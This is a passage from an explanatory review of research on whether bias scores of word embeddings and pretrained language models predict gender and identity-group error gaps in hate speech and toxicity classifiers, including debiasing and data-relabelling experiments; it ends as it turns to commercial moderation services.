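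The 4-point gap could be partly due to chance. If a detector flagged 800 tweets aimed at each gender and 80% of them were hateful, the margin of error on the gap would be about 4 points either way. The 10-point gap is much too large to be due to chance. Kumar and Kumar, by contrast, found almost no difference between GloVe and fastText on Civil Comments, but they measured subgroup AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold or on the share of toxic comments.

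With either embedding, the detector's recall was 6 points lower for hate speech aimed at men. This gap stayed within a narrow range as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues altered the embeddings, even when the WEAT scores changed a lot.

They ran the same experiment on coreference resolution, the task of working out who a pronoun refers to, and WEAT did better. With word2vec, higher WEAT scores correlated moderately and significantly with larger performance gaps between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that don't. The correlations disappeared with fastText, which the team suspects is harder to debias because it builds each word's vector partly from fragments that many other words share.

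### The Spanish results

The Spanish detector was trained on a 2019 collection of tweets about women and migrants. The team trained the embeddings on 10.7 million Spanish tweets. They compared the detector's results on hate speech aimed at women with its results on other hate speech, so this part of the study doesn't compare women with men.

They also had to rewrite the WEAT lists. In the existing translation, the words for science and for the arts were nearly all grammatically feminine, including *ciencia* ("science"), *geometría* ("geometry") and *novela* ("novel"), so the test would partly have measured grammatical gender. They replaced many of the nouns with words that have both masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica* ("scientific"), and included both.

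The detector's F1 was in the high 80s for hate speech against women and in the low 60s for hate speech against migrants. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that slurs specific to women may make hate speech against them easier to detect. For gender, they found no positive correlation between WEAT and either gap under any condition, and a moderate negative correlation with the precision gap for fastText embeddings.

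This is weaker evidence than the English results because there were fewer embeddings and most had similar WEAT scores. The alterations also seem not to have targeted what the test measured. According to the paper, the team moved Spanish words for women and men relative to pleasant and unpleasant words, while the Spanish WEAT for gender compares science with the arts. Moving *mujer* ("woman") away from *odio* ("hatred") would not necessarily bring it closer to *físico* ("physicist").

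### Matching the words to the task

The English tests have a similar problem, which is the main objection to the study. The three WEAT tests cover careers, mathematics and science, and none of their word lists contains an insult. There is no obvious reason why a detector would flag more tweets about women because "she" lies far from "algebra" in the embedding, so the lack of correlation might only mean that the two measures capture different things.

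Katô and Miyao tested this by taking their word lists from the hate speech data. They ranked words by how much more often they appear in hateful tweets than in tweets generally, dropped those found in fewer than ten tweets, and chose eight by hand. These include "idiot", "stupid", "evil" and "hate", as well as several swear words and slurs. The list of harmless words includes "thanks", "win" and "liked". They chose gender words in a similar way and added the missing counterparts to form pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "husband" and "wife".

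They left out three insults for women because of their link with female words. This avoids the problem of shared meaning that affects the SOS score, but the omitted insults may be the words through which an embedding is most likely to affect how a detector treats tweets about women.

For each of word2vec and fastText, they compared 45 embeddings: the original, 20 trained on edited text, and 24 altered with Attract-Repel. The embeddings were trained on tweets from April 2017, when Founta and colleagues collected theirs. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the embeddings' rankings on two measures. The coreference rows give the range over two sentence types, and the columns for the original lists also cover all three WEAT tests.

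| Gap in the application | word2vec, original WEAT lists | word2vec, matched lists | fastText, original WEAT lists | fastText, matched lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, F1 | −0.14 to 0.10 | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.20 to −0.10 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, precision | −0.08 to −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.25 to −0.19 | −0.14 |
| Hate speech, recall | −0.15 to −0.08 | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Hate speech, F1 | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.00 to 0.03 | 0.01 |

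The objection was right for coreference. WEAT had been useless for predicting which embeddings would lead to more bias, but it predicted this well once its word lists used occupations and pronouns from the test sentences. Even then, a system whose embedding had a WEAT score of zero could be biased, with an F1 gap of about 0.1.

For hate speech, matching the words hardly helped. Katô and Miyao also tried RNSB, the score based on a small classifier, and its correlations with the hate speech gaps were no larger than 0.26. They report 48 correlations for gender and hate speech, covering the two scores, four sets of word lists, three gaps and two kinds of embedding. Only one of these, the 0.33 for word2vec and recall, has a p-value below 0.05, while chance alone would produce two or three.

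Embedding bias may still have a small real effect on classifier errors. If an embedding places "he" and "king" nearer to insults, the detector should flag more tweets about men. It would then catch more of the abuse aimed at men, which raises the recall gap, but also wrongly flag more tweets about them, which lowers the precision gap. With matched lists, all four WEAT correlations and all four RNSB correlations for recall and precision have the expected signs. These eight results are not independent, though, because they come from the same embeddings and detectors.

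Katô and Miyao explain that F1 is a poor measure for this purpose because recall and precision are expected to move in opposite directions and largely offset each other.

Random variation between training runs can also hide a relationship. For chance to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.33, it would have to account for roughly nine-tenths of the variation in the recall gap. This is conceivable, because the gap varied little in the earlier study. But then altering the embedding would have made hardly any difference to how much abuse the detector missed, and a better bias score would not be much use either.

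Katô and Miyao say they could not establish the reason, but they suggest that hate speech detection is a different kind of task from coreference resolution. A coreference test checks directly whether a system links "secretary" with "she", much as WEAT does. A hate speech detector has to judge the whole tweet, since one containing "stupid" may or may not be hate speech.

The labelled data probably matters as well. The detector trained on 76,496 labelled tweets, which is enough to learn how a common word such as "she" correlates with the label, regardless of its vector. This would fit the results of Park and colleagues, whose classifiers used the same word2vec vectors but had large gender gaps when trained on sexist tweets and small ones when trained on Founta and colleagues' dataset.

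### Nineteen pretrained models

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about models whose word vectors depend on the surrounding sentence. They compared 19 such models, including versions of BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

They used two main intrinsic measures. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) adapts WEAT to contextualized embeddings. The Increased Log Probability Score (ILPS) uses sentences such as "The woman is ___" and measures how much the word "woman" raises the probability of an attribute in the blank. Both originally used pleasant and unpleasant words, so they also ran CEAT with two lists from Civil Comments: 20 toxic words, including "stupid", "idiot" and "garbage", and 20 words typical of non-toxic comments.

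For toxicity classifiers, they fine-tuned each model on Civil Comments and on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, and calculated the false positive rate for each group. They also had the models continue the *BOLD* prompts and scored the results for toxicity, which requires no fine-tuning. These are the Pearson correlations for gender:

| Measure of the finished system | CEAT, pleasant and unpleasant words | ILPS | CEAT, toxic and non-toxic words |
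|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, Civil Comments | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| False positives, HateXplain | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.91 |

With 19 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.46 to be significant, and none of the six classifier correlations comes close. Matching the words again greatly changed the result for generated text but had little effect on the result for classification.

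A likely reason is that the generated text comes straight from the pretrained model, while a classifier is trained further on labelled comments. That training can overwrite or outweigh any link between gender and insults that the model already had.

The 0.91 correlation is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only 12 models, eight of which are versions of GPT-2 or GPT-Neo. Cao and colleagues excluded seven others that were unsuitable for writing text. If the eight GPT models score higher than the BERT and RoBERTa models on both measures, the correlation could be high even if the two measures are uncorrelated within each group. Gender words may also affect the toxicity scores, as the earlier examples with Perspective and Detoxify suggest.

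Cao and colleagues also summarised bias as the variance of the scores across groups, which, like FPED, does not show which group the bias is against. The two measures would therefore appear to agree even if a pretrained model linked women with insults and the classifier built on it flagged men more often.

Katô and Miyao raise a different objection, that none of the 19 models had been debiased, so their bias may not have varied enough to reveal a correlation. The models also differed in size, design and training text, any of which could affect a classifier's errors. The experiments with altered embeddings control for these differences better.

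Other intrinsic measures may be better predictors. Katô and Miyao cite a 2022 study by Orgad and colleagues that found a measure called compression correlated fairly well with gender bias in applications.

The largest of the 19 models has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results may not hold for larger models. They also may not hold for a language model that judges comments against a written policy, with no further training on labelled comments. If that training removes the link between pretraining bias and classifier errors, pretraining bias might have more influence on the judgments of a model without that training.

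### A balanced test set

*On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, by Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan, reports that scores from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of stereotyped sentence pairs, correlate with classifier errors, and that earlier studies missed the correlation because their test sets were unbalanced.

The team fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa on Civil Comments and began with test comments that mention only one identity group. Of these, 6,046 mention women, of which 10% are toxic, and 3,716 mention men, of which 12% are toxic. To balance the groups, the team used the program AugLy to make a copy of each comment with the gender words and pronouns swapped. They did the same for race and religion by replacing identity terms. The balanced set has 55,476 comments, and the toxic share is the same for every group within a category.

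They then measured three gaps between women and men, all without a sign. The true positive rate is another name for recall.

| Model | Test set | False positive gap | True positive gap | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | original | 0.001 | 0.081 | 0.025 |
| ALBERT | balanced | 0.006 | 0.038 | 0.003 |
| BERT | original | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.026 |
| BERT | balanced | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| RoBERTa | original | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.017 |
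| RoBERTa | balanced | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.011 |

Balancing cut BERT's true positive gap from 0.111 to 0.036 but raised its false positive gap from 0.002 to 0.008. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* describes the overall change as an improvement in fairness, although the classifiers had not changed.

The balanced set contains a female and a male version of each comment, so it is a swap test on real comments, like the one by Garg and colleagues. The original gaps also reflect differences in what people write about women and men. Those differences probably caused much of the original true positive gap, since toxic comments about one gender may be more explicit and easier to detect. A website operator would want to know about that gap too, because users don't write balanced comments.

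Swapping words in toxic comments can also create or remove an insult, a risk that Garg and colleagues described. The team argues that the risk is low in its data because the most common nouns and adjectives are much the same in toxic and non-toxic comments about each group. But a list of ten common words per group would not reveal a put-down such as "You throw like a girl". The paper's example of a swapped comment changes "sir" to "mademoiselle", which few commenters on a news site would write.

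### Testing the correlation with CrowS-Pairs

*On Bias and Fairness in NLP* bases its claim of a consistent positive correlation on three models and three categories: gender, race and religion. A later version of the paper reports separate correlations for each model, calculated from its scores in the three categories. Seven of the nine correlations are positive. The two negative ones are both for BERT, at −0.536 for the false positive gap and −0.369 for the AUC gap.

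Each of these correlations is based on only three points, so it could easily have arisen by chance. The correlations show whether a model with a higher stereotype score for religion than for gender also has a larger error gap for religion. They don't show whether the model with the lowest gender score will have the smallest error gap for gender, which is what a developer choosing between models would want to know.

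The paper publishes all the scores, so both versions of the question are easy to check:

| Scores compared with CrowS-Pairs | False positive gap | True positive gap | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set, three models and three categories | 0.71 | −0.52 | 0.55 |
| Balanced test set, three models and three categories | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Balanced test set, without RoBERTa's religion scores | 0.16 | 0.49 | −0.15 |
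| Balanced test set, gender only, three models | −0.40 | −0.94 | 0.99 |

Pooling all nine combinations of model and category gives three positive correlations on the balanced set. Two of these were already positive on the original set, and balancing lowered both. Only the correlation for the true positive gap changed from negative to positive.

The pattern also depends heavily on one data point, RoBERTa on religion. RoBERTa has the highest stereotype score for religion, 0.771, and its gaps for religion are the largest in the balanced set on all three measures. Without this point, two of the correlations are close to zero and the third is not significant.

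For gender alone, RoBERTa has the highest CrowS-Pairs score of the three models but the smallest false positive and true positive gaps. Choosing the model with the lowest score would have selected ALBERT, which has the largest true positive gap but the smallest AUC gap.

The choice of intrinsic measure matters just as much. In the first version of the paper, scores on the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) correlated negatively with all the error gaps, and a third measure, StereoSet, gave mixed results. A team that had used only SEAT could have concluded that more biased models make fairer classifiers. According to the later version, using several measures helped to reveal the correlation, but if only one measure in three fits the hypothesis, the fit may be due to luck.

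These results don't prove that stereotypes in a pretrained model have no effect on a classifier. Three similar models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The experiments with 45 altered embeddings and with 19 pretrained models are stronger evidence, at least for static embeddings and models of that generation, because they tested the same relationship with far more data. They found little or no relationship for hate speech and toxicity, even with words matched to the task.

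The same paper correlates the error gaps with two properties of the training comments, and this analysis has the same weakness. One property is the difference between groups in the share of toxic comments, which is 0.027 for gender, 0.053 for race and 0.077 for religion. The other is the difference in the number of comments, which is 0.94, 0.97 and 1 after scaling. Both rise from gender to race to religion in nearly equal steps, so their effects can't be separated with only three points. For ALBERT's false positive gap, the correlations are 0.984 and 0.988. The paper nevertheless treats such small differences as a sign that the number of comments matters more.

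### Removing the bias before or after fine-tuning

In a summary of the thesis that includes this work, Elsafoury calls the correlations between bias and fairness mostly insignificant and recommends studying causes instead. The debiasing experiments in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* begin to do this by changing a model or its training data and then remeasuring the classifier's errors.

The team first used SentDebias to remove gender information from the pretrained models, and then fine-tuned them as before. In a separate experiment, they left the pretrained models alone and added swapped copies to the training comments. These are the results for gender on the balanced test set:

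| Model | Change | AUC | False positive gap | True positive gap | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | none | 0.847 | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| ALBERT | gender removed before fine-tuning | 0.840 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| ALBERT | swapped training comments | 0.848 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| BERT | none | 0.830 | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| BERT | gender removed before fine-tuning | 0.841 | 0.011 | 0.049 | 0.006 |
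| BERT | swapped training comments | 0.837 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | none | 0.851 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| RoBERTa | gender removed before fine-tuning | 0.856 | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | swapped training comments | 0.873 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

The 0.090 reported for BERT is probably a misprint for 0.009, since the same paper gives the gap as 0.008 elsewhere. If so, removing gender information slightly increased BERT's false positive gap, although the published table marks the change as a large improvement.

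Removing gender information lowered some gaps and raised others, although the CrowS-Pairs gender scores fell in all three models. The paper treats every fall as a reduction in bias, but a score of 0.5 is neutral. BERT went from 0.580 to 0.427 and ALBERT from 0.541 to 0.461, so both ended almost as far below neutral as they had started above it. Only RoBERTa, which went from 0.606 to 0.467, ended clearly closer to neutral. These results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a classifier if its pretrained model had no gender stereotypes.

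Training on swapped comments narrowed the false positive and true positive gaps in all three models. AUC also rose by 0.001 to 0.022, so the smaller gaps did not come from a loss of accuracy. Some of this improvement comes from the design, as it did for Park and colleagues, because the team made the training and test copies with the same program.

Applying SentDebias after fine-tuning reduced the false positive gap to zero for ALBERT and BERT, but AUC fell to between 0.478 and 0.524 across the three models, which is about what guessing would give.

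## Changing the pretraining or the training data

A toxicity classifier can learn to link a word with toxicity from its pretraining text, its labelled comments or both. It is hard to tell which by comparing finished models, because web pages and comment sections contain many of the same prejudices. Several teams have therefore changed one stage of training, kept the other fixed and measured the resulting classifier's errors.

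### RoBERTa with and without pretraining

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, that a pretrained model's biases pass into the classifiers built on it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the nearly 130,000 Wikipedia comments from Dixon and colleagues and tracked 50 identity terms through fine-tuning.

Before fine-tuning, they had RoBERTa fill in sentences such as "gay people are ___" and ran a sentiment classifier on the 20 likeliest words. The average negative score is the term's bias before fine-tuning. Its bias afterwards is a ratio:

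bias(term) = false positive rate on comments with the term / false positive rate on all comments

If the classifier flags 8% of harmless comments containing "gay" and 2% of harmless comments overall, the ratio is 4. The formula printed in the paper conditions on toxic comments instead, which would make it a ratio of missed abuse. But the paper's text describes false positives, and in their conference slides Steed and colleagues call the score high when a term is "erroneously censored more often than the norm".

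They then damaged the pretrained model to see whether the pattern of bias changed. In some runs they added random noise to its word vectors, and in others they skipped pretraining and started from random weights. The last column gives the correlation, over the 50 terms, between each classifier's bias scores and those of the original:

| Starting point | Accuracy | Correlation with the original pattern |
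|---|---|---|
| Pretrained RoBERTa | 94.3% | |
| Uniform noise in the word vectors | 93.1% | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise in the word vectors | 80.4% | 0.78 |
| No pretraining | 67.4% | 0.64 |

Steed and colleagues conclude that bias after fine-tuning hardly depends on the pretrained model. The median bias shrank slightly with noise or without pretraining, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", stayed the same or grew.

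A correlation of 0.64 leaves more than half of the variation between terms unexplained, so "hardly" seems too strong for the toxicity task. The classifier without pretraining was also very poor. About 90% of the Wikipedia comments are harmless, so if the accuracy figures come from ordinary comments, a classifier that flags nothing would easily beat it. Some of the drop from 1 to 0.64 may be noise from a bad classifier.

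Random damage is also a limited test of the hypothesis, because it erases what a model has learned without giving it a different bias. The team tried a targeted method, SentDebias, but reports results only for another task, predicting occupations.

### Weighing the two sources

To compare the sources of bias, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a term's bias after fine-tuning from its negative sentiment before fine-tuning and the share of its mentions in the labelled data that are toxic. Across all runs with a pretrained model, a rise of 0.1 in negative sentiment is associated with 3.7% more false positives, and a rise of ten percentage points in the toxic share with 6.3% more.

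The paper's appendix breaks these results down by type of run:

| Runs | Coefficient, negative sentiment | Coefficient, toxic share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pretrained model | 0.591 | 0.650 |
| Noise added | 0.255 | 0.556 |
| No pretraining | 0.029 | 0.425 |
| Identity terms removed from the labelled data | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| All pretrained runs | 0.376 | 0.626 |

The two coefficients are nearly equal in the unchanged model, which is the one a developer would use. The pooled coefficient for sentiment is lower because more than half of its observations come from models with noise in their word vectors.

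The labelled data still accounts for more of the differences between terms, because toxic shares vary so much (for example, about 10% for "feminist" and 57% for "gay"). With a coefficient of 0.650, that difference adds about 0.31 to the predicted bias, while one standard deviation of sentiment (0.1) adds about 0.06. In the unchanged model, sentiment alone explains 7% of the variation in bias, and adding the toxic share raises this to 29%.

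Steed and colleagues also argue that the labelled data explains most of the correlation between bias before and after fine-tuning. For toxicity, their tables don't support this well, because the result depends on how pretraining bias is measured. If the argument were right, adding the toxic share of the labelled data to the regression should have shrunk the coefficient for pretraining bias. When bias was measured by sentiment, the coefficient stayed at 0.57. With a second measure, it fell from 0.40 to 0.29 and was no longer significant.

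### Removing the identity terms

If the labelled comments were the only source of the bias, removing the identity terms from them should remove the bias too. Steed and colleagues tried this with and without pretraining. The paper describes the procedure both as dropping comments and as deleting mentions, but in its full form the classifier never meets the terms in labelled data. These are the correlations with the original pattern of bias:

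| | Terms left in | Removed from toxic comments | Removed from all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | (original) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| No pretraining | 0.64 | −0.11 | 0.09 |

The pattern survived almost intact in the pretrained classifiers but disappeared in those without pretraining. It had to disappear there, because a network that starts from random weights and is never trained on text containing "gay" has no information about the word. The classifiers without pretraining also performed poorly, but this can't explain the whole difference, because the same kind of classifier reached 0.64 when the terms were left in.

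Either pretraining or the labelled training data is therefore enough to produce much of the pattern. A pretrained model represents "gay" as similar to words that appear in toxic comments, so what it learns about those words carries over to "gay". A model without pretraining learns to associate "gay" with toxicity from the labelled comments, and Steed and colleagues found that even a few mentions of a word like "gay" were enough.

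The size of the bias could have changed even with a correlation of 0.93. For example, if the ratios for three terms went from 9, 5 and 1 to 5, 3 and 1, the correlation between the old and new ratios would be 1, even though the excess false positives had halved.

*Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by three of the paper's four authors, measured the size of the effect by testing BERT on 89,000 template sentences. Masking the identity terms during training gave an average false positive rate of 7.7%, compared with 7.3% for ordinary training. BERT with ordinary training flagged every harmless sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual".

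They suspected that other words were standing in for the missing ones. To find these proxies, they used normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often chance would put them together:

nPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Normalized pointwise mutual information is 1 for words that always occur together and 0 for words that occur independently. If "gay" and "sexuality" each appear in 10 of 1,000 comments and together in 5, the score is ln 50 / −ln 0.005, or 0.74.

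Panda and colleagues masked the identity terms and every word that scored above a threshold with any of them. The average false positive rate fell to 1.8%, and overall accuracy rose from 95.9% to 96.6%. Masking 30% of words at random had no such effect. On real Wikipedia comments, the false positive rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, while accuracy fell from 98.4% to 98.1%.

The words most closely tied to "gay" included "lesbian" and "sexuality" but also "sucks", "die" and several swear words. Masking therefore removes some real signs of abuse from the classifier's input, so the classifier could miss more abuse on a site where such words are common.

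### Where gender words fit in

"Male" and "female" are among the 50 terms, but neither paper reports separate toxicity figures for them. Steed and colleagues single out "gay" and "jewish" in their charts, but the results for those terms may not apply to gender words. "Gay" is used as an insult in web text far more often than "female", so pretraining probably does less to make a classifier treat "female" as toxic.

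In their only experiment devoted to gender, RoBERTa was used to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The bias score compares how often the classifier correctly identifies, for example, surgeons whose biographies originally used "she" with how often it correctly identifies surgeons whose biographies used "he".

Pretraining made much less difference here than in the toxicity task. Without it, the pattern of gaps had a correlation of 0.93 with the original, compared with 0.64 for toxicity. Even at 50 times its normal strength, SentDebias left the correlation at 0.96. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

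The amount of labelled data may explain the contrast. The 400,000 biographies provide about 14,000 per occupation on average, while only about 640 of the Wikipedia comments contain "gay". A model given thousands of labelled examples can learn from them with little help from pretraining. The same may hold for common words such as "woman" and "she" in a large set of comments, but none of these experiments tested this for toxicity.

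Changing the labelled data did not always narrow the gaps either. When Steed and colleagues dropped biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the gaps barely changed, with a correlation of 0.94. Balancing the numbers leaves in words such as "mother", which still reveal gender. Panda and colleagues found that "husband" indicated a woman's biography, because it usually appears in phrases like "her husband". Swapping gender words in the training text changes their contexts as well as the counts, and it narrowed the gaps in earlier experiments with toxicity classifiers.

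A study of Bengali supports the view that labelled data can set the direction of a gender bias. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) fine-tuned the same pretrained models on many collections of text labelled for sentiment. With 13 collections, one model consistently rated sentences about men more positively, but the direction of the bias shifted with the choice of data. The pretrained model also mattered, as one built for Bengali changed more easily in fine-tuning than a multilingual one. Park and colleagues' results on sexist and abusive tweets had a similar pattern.

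### Mitigation in an earlier round of training

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, seem to contradict the finding that changes before fine-tuning do little. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one hate speech dataset, penalising it for relying on identity terms. They then discarded the output layer and fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset without the penalty.

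The penalty works on individual words. For each of 25 identity terms, the method measures how much the prediction changes when the term is deleted, squares the change and adds it to the training loss:

loss = ordinary loss + α × Σ (change when the term is deleted)²

The setting α controls how strongly training discourages such changes.

For the second collection, they used posts from the social network Gab and, separately, posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The template gap in the table is the same kind of sum as FPED. The news column is the false positive rate on harmless *New York Times* sentences that contain an identity term.

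| Training | Gab, template gap | Gab, news | Stormfront, template gap | Stormfront, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second collection only | 20.0 | 27.9% | 11.5 | 26.9% |
| Both, no penalty | 14.0 | 33.3% | 8.3 | 23.0% |
| Both, penalty in the first round | 12.2 | 24.7% | 6.9 | 18.8% |
| Second collection only, with penalty | 4.2 | 18.8% | 3.8 | 16.3% |

Some of the mitigation carried over, but less than it appears from the first and third rows. Most of the fall in the template gap came from training on more hate speech, which narrowed the gap even without a penalty. The penalty lowered the gap by only 1.8 on Gab and 1.4 on Stormfront, and results varied by more than that between runs. The clearest gain was on news sentences after training on Stormfront, where the false positive rate fell by 4 points and varied little between runs.

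Applying the penalty directly in the final round worked better on every measure in the table, but it lowered the F1 score, from 49.6 to 43.4 on Gab. The carried-over version did not lower the F1 score.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the effect survives because, after the first round, the model gives identity terms less weight and small changes to its parameters barely alter that weight. The second round therefore undoes the mitigation slowly at first.

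The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Steed and colleagues altered a model before it was trained on any labelled data. Jin and colleagues changed theirs while fine-tuning it on labelled hate speech, and directly penalised the behaviour they later measured. Their result shows that one round of fine-tuning can influence the next, which fits the view that labelled data matters a lot. It does not show that removing stereotypes from a pretrained model would have the same effect.

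The carry-over was also unreliable when Jin and colleagues tried to reduce several biases at once. In one version that also targeted bias against African American English, the template gap on Gab was about 21, slightly worse than with no mitigation.

For gender, they report that the word penalty was ineffective. They instead trained the model so that a second network couldn't work out a person's gender from the model's internal vectors. They applied this method while training on biographies, then fine-tuned the model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The gap in F1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was 9.3, compared with 10.5 when the biography training had no mitigation. But the gap was smaller still, 8.0, when they skipped the biographies. They did not test gender bias in hate speech or toxicity classifiers.

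### Filtering and relabelling the comments

If much of the bias comes from the labelled data, improving that data seems the obvious response. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared automatic ways to do this, using a large version of RoBERTa and 86,000 tweets from the dataset by Founta and colleagues. It measured false positives on tweets that mention minority identities, such as "female", "gay" and "Muslim".

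Most of the methods tested keep only a third of the training tweets. AFLite drops tweets that simple classifiers label correctly, on the theory that a single word is enough to predict their labels. DataMaps sorts tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard sets by how confidently and consistently a model labels them during training.

| Training tweets | Correlation of identity terms with the toxic label | False positive rate, tweets with identity terms |
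|---|---|---|
| All | 0.045 | 10.2% |
| Random third | 0.035 | 9.3% |
| AFLite | 0.043 | 11.3% |
| Ambiguous third | 0.013 | 7.4% |
| Hardest third | 0.008 | 6.3% |
| Easiest third | 0.077 | 5.9% |

The classifier trained on the easiest tweets had the fewest false positives, even though those tweets had the strongest correlation between identity terms and toxicity. It also had the lowest F1 score in the table on tweets with identity terms, 86.8 compared with 89.8 for the classifier trained on all the tweets, so it probably missed more toxic ones. The correlation between identity terms and toxicity in a training set is therefore an unreliable predictor of a pretrained classifier's false positives, at least when the correlations are this weak.

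Zhou and colleagues also trained the main classifier alongside a simple one that is given only suspect words. The simple classifier learns to predict labels from those words, so the main one has to learn from the rest of the tweet. The team then discards the simple one. The false positive rate on tweets with identity terms rose to 11.2% when the word list included those terms, and to 14.0% when it contained only swear words.

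They then corrected labels instead, but only for bias against African American English. They had GPT-3 rewrite the toxic tweets in that dialect in a form of English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier labeled the rewritten tweet non-toxic, they changed the original's label to match. They changed 954 of 8,260 labels this way. Three of the authors checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

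Relabelling lowered the false positive rate on tweets in the dialect from 16.8% to 12.7%. The best automatic method, training on the hardest third, lowered it to 13.7%. On tweets from people who had stated their race, relabelling narrowed the difference in flagging rates between Black and white authors from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points, while training on the hardest third narrowed it only to 5.3.

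These results support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that correcting labels works better than automatic debiasing, though by only one point on the first measure. The conclusion doesn't extend to gender words, because the method assumes that a tweet and its translation deserve the same label. The team notes that this assumption fails for identity terms, since replacing one changes the sentence's meaning. Correcting labels for gender would probably require people to reread the tweets, as the gender studies student did for Waseem and Hovy.

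### Changing the pretraining text

Changing the pretraining text tests the effect of pretraining more directly than adding noise to a finished model. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained copies of RoBERTa on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same hate speech data with the same settings.

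Overall performance stayed about the same, but the detectors differed significantly in how well they handled hate speech against different identity groups. Because only the extra pretraining text varied, this is good evidence that pretraining can affect a classifier even after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of labelled examples. The team had filtered out openly hateful text, so ordinary political writing was enough to make a difference. However, the hate speech in the data is sorted by the group it targets, so the result probably concerns missed abuse more than false alarms on harmless comments.

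Pretraining a model from scratch on altered text takes so much computing that such experiments have been rare. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reduced the computing needed from more than 500 GPU hours to about 30 by training a small BERT-like model on 100 million words. Male terms make up 2.07% of that text and female terms 1.03%.

In one experiment, researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word. In another, they deleted the 3.39% of sentences that automatic classifiers labeled toxic or hateful. Both changes lowered the model's average score on two tests of stereotypes, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Duplicating or deleting the same number of other sentences had a smaller effect, so the amount of text alone didn't explain the results. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely lowered the score surprisingly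 little.

Toxic pretraining text thus seems to strengthen stereotypes, but this is limited evidence about toxicity classifiers. Trhlik and colleagues did not build a classifier, and stereotype scores have so far predicted classifier errors poorly. Detoxify, one of the tools used to choose which sentences to delete, may also react to identity terms, so the deletions could have removed harmless sentences about women or minorities along with the abuse.

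*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a more precise intervention, swapping the gender of pronouns only in pretraining documents that mention particular professions. Its gender experiment also concerns occupations rather than toxicity, but the same approach could test whether swapping "woman" and "man" near insults changes a toxicity classifier's scores.

### Leaving out the labelled data

Large language models can judge text from a prompt, without fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gender bias carries over when they are used this way, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (Mistral, Falcon and two Llama 3 models).

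The task was again to decide which of two occupations a pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They calculated this first from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation, then from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 in every model. It stayed at 0.90 or above when they varied the number of worked examples in the prompt and how stereotyped those examples were.

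Such high correlations are not very surprising, since prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged and both measurements use the same sentences and the same score. Most earlier studies, by contrast, compared two different kinds of test after further training. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause and did not test toxicity.

A high correlation is again weak evidence about the size of the bias. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers asked the question as a prompt, although the bias was still in the same direction for most occupations.

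## Deployed moderation services and language models as judges

Finding the source of a bias usually requires access to the model or its training data, but many websites use moderation systems that outsiders can't inspect. A site sends a comment to a company's server and gets back one or more scores. An auditor can send test texts in the same way and compare the scores, but can only infer why they differ.

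### Five commercial services

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five such services between March and August 2024. Google's service ran on its PaLM 2 language model, and Perspective ran on multilingual models based on BERT. OpenAI gave a version name, text-moderation-001, but no details of the model behind it. Amazon and Microsoft did not disclose their models.

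The test texts came from four collections, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts for each group. These are the results for Civil Comments:

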